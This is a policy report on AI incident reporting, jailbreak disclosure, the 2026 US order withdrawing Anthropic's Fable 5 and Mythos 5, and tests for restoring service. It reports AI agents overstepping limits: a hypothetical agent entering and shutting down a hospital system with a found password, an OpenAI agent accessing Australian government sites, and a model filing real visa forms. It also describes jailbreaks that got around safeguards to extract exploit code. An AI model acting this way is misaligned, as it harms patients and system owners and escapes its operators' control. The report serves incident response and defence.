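### One incident on every clock

Suppose a contractor asks an AI agent to clear out old files on a Dublin hospital's network. The agent finds a password, uses it to enter the hospital's medication-ordering system without being told to, and shuts the system down. The hospital restores the system from a backup six hours later.

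The developer of the underlying model learns all this at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. At 15:00 on Wednesday, the hospital tells the developer that a patient received a wrong dose during the outage and was injured.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| White House demand of October 2026 | Monday 09:00 | Immediately |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | Monday 09:00 | Wednesday 3 March, if the disruption was irreversible |
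| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Monday 09:00 | Saturday 6 March |
| All three states, imminent danger | Wednesday 15:00 | Thursday 4 March, 15:00, if the incident still endangers patients |
| New York and Illinois, ordinary report | Wednesday 15:00 | Saturday 6 March, 15:00 |
| California, ordinary report | Wednesday 15:00 | Thursday 18 March |

The two-day EU deadline probably doesn't apply, since the hospital got its system back. But on Monday morning the developer may not know whether the backup will work. It would be safer to prepare a report for Wednesday and drop it if the system recovers.

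The state reporting deadlines don't start running until Wednesday, because nobody had been injured before then. Even then, the developer's lawyers could argue about whether this was a "loss of control", which the state laws don't define. The reporting sections don't require the harm to occur inside the state, so an injury in Dublin can still require reports to New York, Illinois and California.

Small changes to the facts affect which rules apply. The last column of this table uses NIST, NSA and CISA's October 2026 definition of a control incident, which depends on whether an agent acted without instructions.

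| What happened | State laws | EU Code | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shuts down the system, but nobody is hurt | No, unless it also deceived the developer in the way the laws describe | Probably | Yes |
| The shutdown injures a patient | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directed the agent, and the shutdown injures a patient | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| The developer blocks the agent just before it enters the system | No | No | Near-miss |
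| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | No |

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, yet the states require a report only once the theft has led to an injury.

The pathogen example has a similar gap. If a user has obtained a working design but nobody has fallen ill, the risk has not yet materialised and nobody has lost control of the model. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because it covers only dangers posed by an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. The EU rules depend mainly on harm that has occurred, and the federal definition excludes actions that a user directed. A developer in this position should call the authorities anyway. In the United States, each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, and the plan should include the coordinator's number.

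A developer could avoid much of this legal analysis by preparing one short notice within 24 hours of any severe incident and sending it wherever a duty might apply. The burden is small because all three states let developers amend a report later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description in plain language.

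### Reasons to stay silent

A candid report can hurt the company that files it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that details of what failed and what engineers knew at the time are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

The laws partly protect developers who report incidents. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and developers sign the EU Code on the understanding that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to Europe's data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The state exemptions prevent journalists and competitors from obtaining reports this way, but do not by themselves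 stop a court from ordering the company to produce its records. In Illinois the report also goes directly to the Attorney General, and New York's office must consider forwarding it to that state's Attorney General, who can sue for the penalties.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strict conflict-of-interest standards. They also object that a threshold based on computing power misses much of the danger from agents and open models. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer could have monitored such a worm through its own servers, so reports would have to come from the businesses and people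 who run the models or are attacked.

These criticisms are strongest for minor incidents and near-misses, which a company can often keep quiet. Keeping quiet about a serious incident is unwise, because victims, employees or outside researchers may reveal it, and the company would then have to explain the delay as well.

### The federal government's demands since October 2026

Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose any incident involving their models immediately and repair the harm without delay. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices the next day.

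Hoefer describes these efforts as differing in scope. The task force covers many kinds of incident, including jailbreaks. The agencies' guidance deals with AI agents that exceed their instructions, and it sets up channels for developers to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. The guidance covers a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

When Hoefer wrote in early November, the government was still setting up this process. He mentions no form, deadline in hours or penalty attached to the White House demand. A developer can't safely base its plan on an unfinished process, but it can prepare the information any such process is likely to need.

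Reporting "immediately" is impractical if it means reporting every classifier flag, because most alarms are false and the developer would overwhelm officials with harmless conversations. The developer could instead telephone the government once the incident lead rates an incident as severe, even if the cause is still unknown, and follow up in writing within 24 hours.

A finished federal process might also simplify state reporting. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois has a similar provision. The developer would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report when filing it. A federal rule based only on the control-incident definition would be a poor substitute because it would omit attacks that a person directed.

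### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government website connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the government on 10 September.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that the notice was an email to a public mailbox. Later that month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached at least one government website. OpenAI then said its models had accessed four such sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It apologised, admitted it should have responded better, and offered experts and funding to the affected agencies. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a government committee hearing in early October.

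The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered it in August, so at least ten of those days, and possibly as many as 40, passed after the company knew. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay before the discovery, and the rest of the delay was the time taken to decide whom to tell and to tell them.

The state reporting rules would have done little to help Australia. No injury had occurred, so the access would not have been a critical safety incident unless the model's behaviour met the narrow test for deception. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer must report it only to a state office, and the rules don't require it to inform the organisation whose systems the model entered. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require that, but a developer shouldn't wait for its lawyers to confirm this before informing the organisation.

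A public mailbox is a bad place for an urgent warning because nobody may read it for days, and whoever does may not recognise what it means. Telephoning Australia's national cyber agency and the affected department's security team would have been better. The plan should treat a notice as delivered only when a named person has confirmed that they understand it. If nobody confirms within two hours, the developer should try the next contact, including an embassy if necessary.

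### The visa forms

Anthropic handled a similar but less serious problem more directly. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to Hoefer, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026.

The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the government, along with other unintended actions by its models, so the government did not have to trace the applications itself. Anthropic disclosed the episode publicly in October.

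This is some evidence that a company can report an embarrassing incident before anyone else exposes it. It is weak evidence that a company will do so quickly, because the first applications dated from May. Anthropic was also slow to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip they had received. It took 72 days to notice the tip and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay.

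A developer should record when each incident happened, when staff noticed it, and when the affected party learned of it. The legal deadlines described above run only from discovery, so a company could meet every one of them while leaving a victim uninformed for months.

### Warning other developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that defeated safety training, and the same strings often worked on hosted models from OpenAI and Google, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude. The developer that discovers such a flaw may be the only one able to warn the others.

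NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from formal reports to government. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, aimed at collective learning and prevention. A formal report notifies a designated authority of one qualifying incident. When a developer files a report with California, its competitors may not hear about the flaw in time, because the report is confidential and officials may not pass it on.

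Developers share much of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers outside the forum, including those in countries whose companies rarely join such bodies, have to be reached another way, so the plan should list a security contact at every major developer.

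A useful warning tells the recipient what to look for and how to check its own model. It need not contain a working attack. For example:

> Since 4 March, a jailbreak disguised as a translation exercise has caused our current model to give weapons advice. We have not tested it on your models. Search for long prompts that change language mid-sentence. The attached test uses the same method to extract a harmless password. We have blocked the attack and plan to publish a summary on 18 March. Please confirm that you have received this.

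The harmless test lets a competitor find out whether its own model has the flaw without handling dangerous material. If the competitor's engineers need the real prompts to build a defence, the sender can share those prompts with a few named people over an encrypted connection.

Cybersecurity teams already label such messages using the Traffic Light Protocol. A red label restricts a message to the people who receive it, amber lets them share it within their organisation where necessary, green allows wider sharing in the security community, and clear allows anyone to pass it on. The federal agencies put the clear label on their October practices. A sample of a working jailbreak would normally be labelled red.

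A developer may delay warning its competitors because they could tell customers that its model is unsafe. Developers can agree in advance to a rule that bars them from using warnings in their marketing. The sender can also leave out the number of affected customers, since competitors can fix their own models without it.

### When publication helps attackers

Publishing a jailbreak before developers have blocked it can increase the harm it causes. Suppose that 20 people know about the jailbreak, publication would attract 2,000 more, and other developers need five days to update their classifiers. Publishing at once would give those 2,000 people up to five days to use it. Ordinary users would gain little, because they can't repair a hosted model.

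The case for prompt disclosure is stronger when the people notified can protect themselves. If an agent has stolen customers' passwords, the developer can tell customers immediately so that they can change their passwords, without explaining how the agent got them. If attackers are already sharing a jailbreak on public forums, staying silent about it mostly leaves other defenders uninformed.

Software companies face the same conflict. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it. AI developers may need less than 90 days for hosted models. They can update a classifier in days, and the update then protects everyone who uses the service, whereas software companies often have to wait for customers to install a fix.

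Disclosing a jailbreak is harder for open-weight models, because nobody can update all the copies on private machines and the jailbreak may keep working on them for years. The developer can still announce that the flaw exists and describe the harm, while permanently withholding the exact prompts.

In most cases, the order could be as follows:

1. Tell the people and organisations that can stop immediate harm, including known victims.
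2. File the reports that the law requires.
3. Warn developers that may share the flaw.
4. Publish a short statement of what happened and who should take action.
5. Publish the technical details once the main developers have blocked the attack, or by a fixed date.

Several of these steps can happen on the same day. The fixed date keeps a company from using the risk of copycats as an excuse to delay publication indefinitely. A developer should also write the public statement on the first day, because a leak could force it to publish early. Anthropic followed roughly this order with the espionage campaign that misused Claude Code. It told victims and the authorities during its investigation and published an account about two months after it first noticed the activity.

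### What authorities could do with a notice

A notice is more useful when the recipient can act on it. The state laws require little information and give officials few immediate tasks. California's emergency office must review each report and may pass it to other parts of government, but the reporting section does not require the office to help contain the incident. New York sends the reports to a department that mainly regulates banks and insurers. Its annual summary of incidents, which starts in 2028, could improve future safety rules but would come too late to help anyone affected by an attack.

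The federal government's plan for cyber incidents is a better starting point. A draft update from CISA (2025) divides the response into four lines of effort. Asset response helps victims protect and repair their systems. Threat response covers investigating the crime and pursuing whoever is responsible. Intelligence support provides a wider picture of the danger, and affected entity response keeps the victim's own operations going. The plan provides a flexible structure, not detailed steps.

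An AI incident could fit this structure if the notice contained the right facts:

| What the developer reports | What an authority could do |
|---|---|
| The systems an agent entered and the passwords it took | Warn the owners and help them shut it out |
| Account and payment records, where the law allows | Identify the people who directed the model |
| The kind of pathogen a user was trying to make | Ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to look for related orders |
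| Evidence that someone has stolen the weights | Ask cloud companies to search for unauthorised copies |
| A flaw that other models may share | Warn developers that have no private channel with the sender |
| Behaviour that the developer can't explain | Send government experts to test the model |

Governments with the power to order a withdrawal can also use a notice to decide whether to do so, but they need enough expertise to judge what the company has told them. In a November report on government preparedness, CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, called the present arrangements insufficient because technical knowledge of advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. It named incident response as one of three capacities government needs, along with awareness of what is happening and the ability to change policy quickly.

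RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control incidents treats detection, escalation and containment as the main parts of emergency preparedness. In these incidents, people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. A developer's notice matters most during escalation. If the company and the government disagree about what counts as an emergency, a correct warning may wait in a queue with routine reports. They could prevent this by agreeing on a few severity levels and a government response for each, such as a call within an hour between the developer's incident lead and a duty officer.

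The US government accepted much of this in principle in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's call to build AI incidents into existing response doctrine for the public and private sectors. Until duty officers, experts and secure channels are in place, a developer should assume that a government can pass on a warning and investigate a crime, but may not be able to help contain the model. The developer should state plainly in its notice what help it wants, and should notify the authorities while continuing to contain the model itself.

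## When a government orders a model withdrawn

A developer that reports an incident usually still decides what to restrict. In June 2026, the US government made part of that decision for Anthropic. Three days after releasing its two newest models, the company withdrew them from all customers worldwide.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove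 and Metz, 2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

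Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would comply by disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. In that time Anthropic had to read the order, decide how to comply and switch the models off.

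On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, about 18 days after the public lost access.

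### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking every connection from abroad would have met only part of the order, because the developer can't tell a French student in Boston from her American classmates. People who reach the model through another company's product are even harder to check.

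Anthropic also withdrew Mythos 5, even though it already had a list of vetted organisations for that model. The list did not identify individual people, and large companies employ foreign nationals. On 26 June, Lutnick removed this obstacle by clearing the approved organisations together with their foreign employees. He also cleared Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the first order had covered. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, had pointed out that keeping these employees away from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

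A developer has to build a narrow correction before it needs one. Checking the nationality of every member of the public would be intrusive and slow, and people could lie. Preparing the customers whom an interruption would harm most is more practical. Suppose 40 people at a US water company use a model to check the software that controls its pumps, and six of them are foreign nationals without permanent residence. If the company has given the other 34 separate, verified logins, an order like Lutnick's would cut off six users instead of 40. The company would need legal advice first, since asking employees about their citizenship can lead to discrimination claims.

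The next order may restrict access by something other than nationality, such as country, industry or feature. A developer would therefore do better to record several facts about each business account, and practise restricting access by any of them, than to build a control for nationality alone.

Technical controls help only if the order allows them. Lutnick's licence requirement applied to the whole model, so switching off Fable 5's answers about security would not have satisfied it. The plan should name someone who can call the issuing department the night the order arrives and propose a narrower restriction.

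### The case for the order and the case against it

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the vulnerabilities, but people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the demonstration code was the main one, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

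David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after Amodei refused. By Anthropic's account, reported in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), its staff told officials that the technique was relatively simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

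Officials gave other reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A single source also reported that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

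They also disagreed about what would end the restriction. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the flaw. An official told Mills that the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. After two weeks of testing, it reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also warned that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

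Many security specialists agreed, and more than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her, and called the order misguided. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour it described, and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders.

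Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the dispute to two theories of when a government should restrict a model:

- On the **incremental-risk** theory, a government should ask how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do. If other models give the same help, withdrawing one of them costs its users a great deal and denies an attacker little.
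- On the **capability-based** theory, having a dangerous ability is enough, whatever other models can do. A government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late.

Anthropic's defence depends on the incremental theory. Hoefer thinks officials may drift towards the capability-based theory because it is easier to apply, as it doesn't require them to know what every other model can do. It would also allow them to restrict almost any frontier model.

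Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have extracted on harder targets, where Anthropic says Mythos 5 outperforms every other model. The company says the technique did not expose that superior ability. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding would count heavily against the order, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

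The government had a milder option than total withdrawal. Fable 5 already had a filter that sent many security questions to an older model, and Anthropic could have widened it in days. A wider filter ended the dispute. On the public evidence, the government restricted far more than it needed to.

Two possibilities could change that judgement. If Anthropic did refuse any temporary repair, officials could not have obtained the milder step just by asking, though they could still have ordered it with a deadline. Officials may also have had undisclosed intelligence about foreign access.

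### What is still secret

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, but the letter gave no technical evidence. The Amazon report and any government assessment of it remain unpublished. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns before the partial clearance.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, when it first raised its concerns with Anthropic, who could restore access, and on what criteria. A developer that receives such an order should ask the department the same questions on the first day, because it cannot know what to fix without the criteria.

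### The terms of return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported technique, and says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging.

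Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and its staff will help them test both. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will provide people and computing power for joint research. It will also help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

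Anthropic also proposed a common way to score jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The table applies the proposal's four criteria to the Amazon finding. The ratings are illustrative and rest mostly on Anthropic's own description.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives help that other tools cannot | Low, if weaker models give the same answers |
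| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low, if it only unlocked routine code review |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill or effort turns it into an attack | Uncertain: simple to use, but the flaws were minor |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find it | High, once news reports had described it |

In June, Anthropic said the technique's simplicity was a reason not to worry. But on Anthropic's own scale, simplicity makes a jailbreak more serious, and the total stays low only because there is no capability gain. Both sides could use the scale and still disagree about Fable 5, but they would know to test for capability gain. Anthropic promised to begin preliminary repairs as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to have a team watching for reports at all hours.

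Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His approval, after a shutdown he had caused, looks much like a licence, although an executive order earlier in June had set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly avoided a licensing system.

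### Effects on customers and cloud platforms

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software lost access to it without notice. Willison's script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, which a person could act on, but software needs its own instructions for switching models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that some customers whose systems automatically adopt the newest model may have depended on Fable 5 without having chosen it. The law firm also advised customers to check their own policies and promises to clients before switching, and to confirm that no outside supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model.

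Customers couldn't tell how long they would need a substitute. During the outage, thezvi reported in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that prediction markets put the chance of Fable 5 returning by 1 July at about 55%. A customer should therefore choose a fallback that it could use for months.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users of Anthropic's own services got Fable 5 back a little earlier than Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers. US organisations on the approved list regained Mythos 5 from 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The effects also reached OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

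Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted programming more than before. The programming complaints fit Anthropic's warning. The biology complaints are harder to connect with the settlement, because the new classifier dealt with hacking and Fable 5 had filtered biology questions since launch. All these complaints were users' impressions rather than measurements. A developer could settle such complaints by running the same harmless requests before and after a correction and publishing how many the model blocked each time.

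Other users objected that subscriptions would cover Fable 5 only briefly, after which they would have to pay for each use. This was a commercial decision, but many customers encountered the new pricing and the new filter in the same week. A developer that wants people to accept a safety restriction should avoid announcing a price change alongside it.

### What US export law allows

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

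The letter took effect without public consultation or a hearing. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, not his bureau, assesses models.

Export controls may not apply here because Anthropic hosted its models and did not give customers the weights. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside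 these rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on another model's answers, a method called distillation, so access may pass on some of the technology. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the cautious case for stopping a possible export first and settling the technical merits later. These arguments are strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff who can handle the weights, and much weaker for a member of the public asking Fable 5 to edit a letter.

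Anthropic had few ways to contest the order quickly. It could apply for a licence. Export regulations also allow appeals within the Commerce Department, but Kessler normally decides them, and his superior had signed the letter. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies, so a challenger's main remaining claims are that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

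Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. In a separate dispute, a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A company can therefore defeat a national security claim in court, but that ruling came months after the blacklisting, and few customers would wait that long for a model.

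Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process. A US developer should plan for another such letter, even though no court has settled whether the power covers hosted models.

### What the European Commission can order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

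Before ordering a withdrawal, the Commission may demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate the model itself, through an API or by inspecting its source code. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments there, the Commission may make them legally binding, which could end the matter without a withdrawal.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not repeat this condition for withdrawal, which is odd because withdrawal is the harsher measure. EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so they would probably expect evidence at least as strong for withdrawal.

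| | US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | European Commission, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Exports and foreign nationals; lawyers dispute whether this includes hosted use | Models offered on the EU market |
| Procedure | A private letter that takes effect at once | A formal request, which may follow an evaluation or a dialogue |
| Evidence | An "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | Withdrawal must be necessary and appropriate |
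| Reasons | The letter named a risk but gave no technical findings | The Commission must state the exact grounds |
| Hearing beforehand | None | At least ten working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
| Appeal | Within the department, with limited review by courts | To the EU's General Court, which can suspend a measure while it decides |
| Use so far | June 2026 | None known |

The right of appeal may be less secure than it looks, because a company might first have to persuade the court that a "request" is a binding decision. The Commission's power took effect on 2 August 2026, too late for the Fable 5 dispute, and the Commission does not appear to have used it since.

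An EU order would be easier to carry out narrowly, because it would apply to a market rather than to people of particular nationalities. Developers can block access from a country fairly well by using location. In 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and kept it running elsewhere.

The EU's hearing gives a developer time to propose something milder than withdrawal, but the model stays in use in the meantime. Ten working days from Lutnick's letter would have ended on 26 June, the day he partly cleared Mythos 5. For a narrow jailbreak whose results other models could reproduce, two weeks of continued use would probably have done less harm than the shutdown. But two weeks would be far too long if a jailbreak yielded working weapon designs, and the Commission would then have to use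 the urgency exception to act first and hear the company afterwards.

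## Restoring service and learning from the incident

The US government decided when Fable 5 could return, but a developer that restricts a model on its own initiative has to make that decision itself, while customers press for access and tired staff want to finish. The developer should write its conditions for restoring service before any incident, because people who write them during one may accept whatever fix is ready.

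### Four conditions for return

O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors and testers, but they leave the exact conditions to the developer. These four would cover most incidents:

| Condition | Evidence that meets it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Staff understand the cause | They can make the fault appear and disappear by changing the suspected cause | The fault has not recurred since the restriction began |
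| The fix works | The model withstands new tests and attacks that staff did not use to build the fix | The original attack no longer works |
| Monitoring would catch a repeat | Staff replay the incident, and an alert reaches someone in time to act | The monitor has been silent |
| Someone independent agrees | A named person outside the product team signs, and is free to refuse | The product's owner has consulted a safety adviser |

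OpenAI had not met the first condition when it resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, and agents soon reached the internet again. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, questions how quickly the company restarted the tests, among other decisions. It says attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI on such decisions.

NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations, in the title of their practice on recovery, to "verify and strengthen" containment before agents resume work, so restoring the containment that failed would not be enough.

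When staff can't find the cause of a fault, they may still be able to restore part of the service if the fault appears only under conditions they can rule out. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it uses a web browser, they could restore it without the browser.

The product's owner should supply evidence but have no vote, because the owner's results suffer each day the model stays off. O'Brien and colleagues warn that some contracts add to the pressure by setting a maximum time for resolving an incident.

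### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a repaired model fails on a share *p* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. So 3,000 trials without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

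| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10,000 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Ten failures may be acceptable if they produce insults, but not if they produce weapon designs. The developer should therefore first decide what failure rate it can tolerate, then use that rate to calculate how many trials to run.

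A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials. If staff then change the model, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a fix works if the team has tested several fixes. A fix that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a team tests ten such fixes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Requiring a fix to pass a second run of 3,000 new trials cuts this to about 2.5%.

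Good fixes can fail the test too. A fix with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still produce at least one failure in 78% of such tests. Staff need either a fix with a failure rate well below the limit or a larger test that allows for a few failures.

The trials also have to be independent. If a team writes 30 attack templates and makes 100 small variations of each, it has 3,000 prompts but may have tested only 30 methods. If success depends on the method and all 30 fail, the results support an upper limit of about 10% on the attack success rate.

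### Why attackers break the calculation

The calculation applies to failures that arise at random, such as those ordinary customers run into by chance, but attackers look for failures deliberately. If one method in 10,000 defeats the fix, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen methods has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adjusts each attempt may find it much sooner, and can then reuse and share it. The failure rate for people who know the method could be close to 100%, even though the test correctly put the average below 0.1%.

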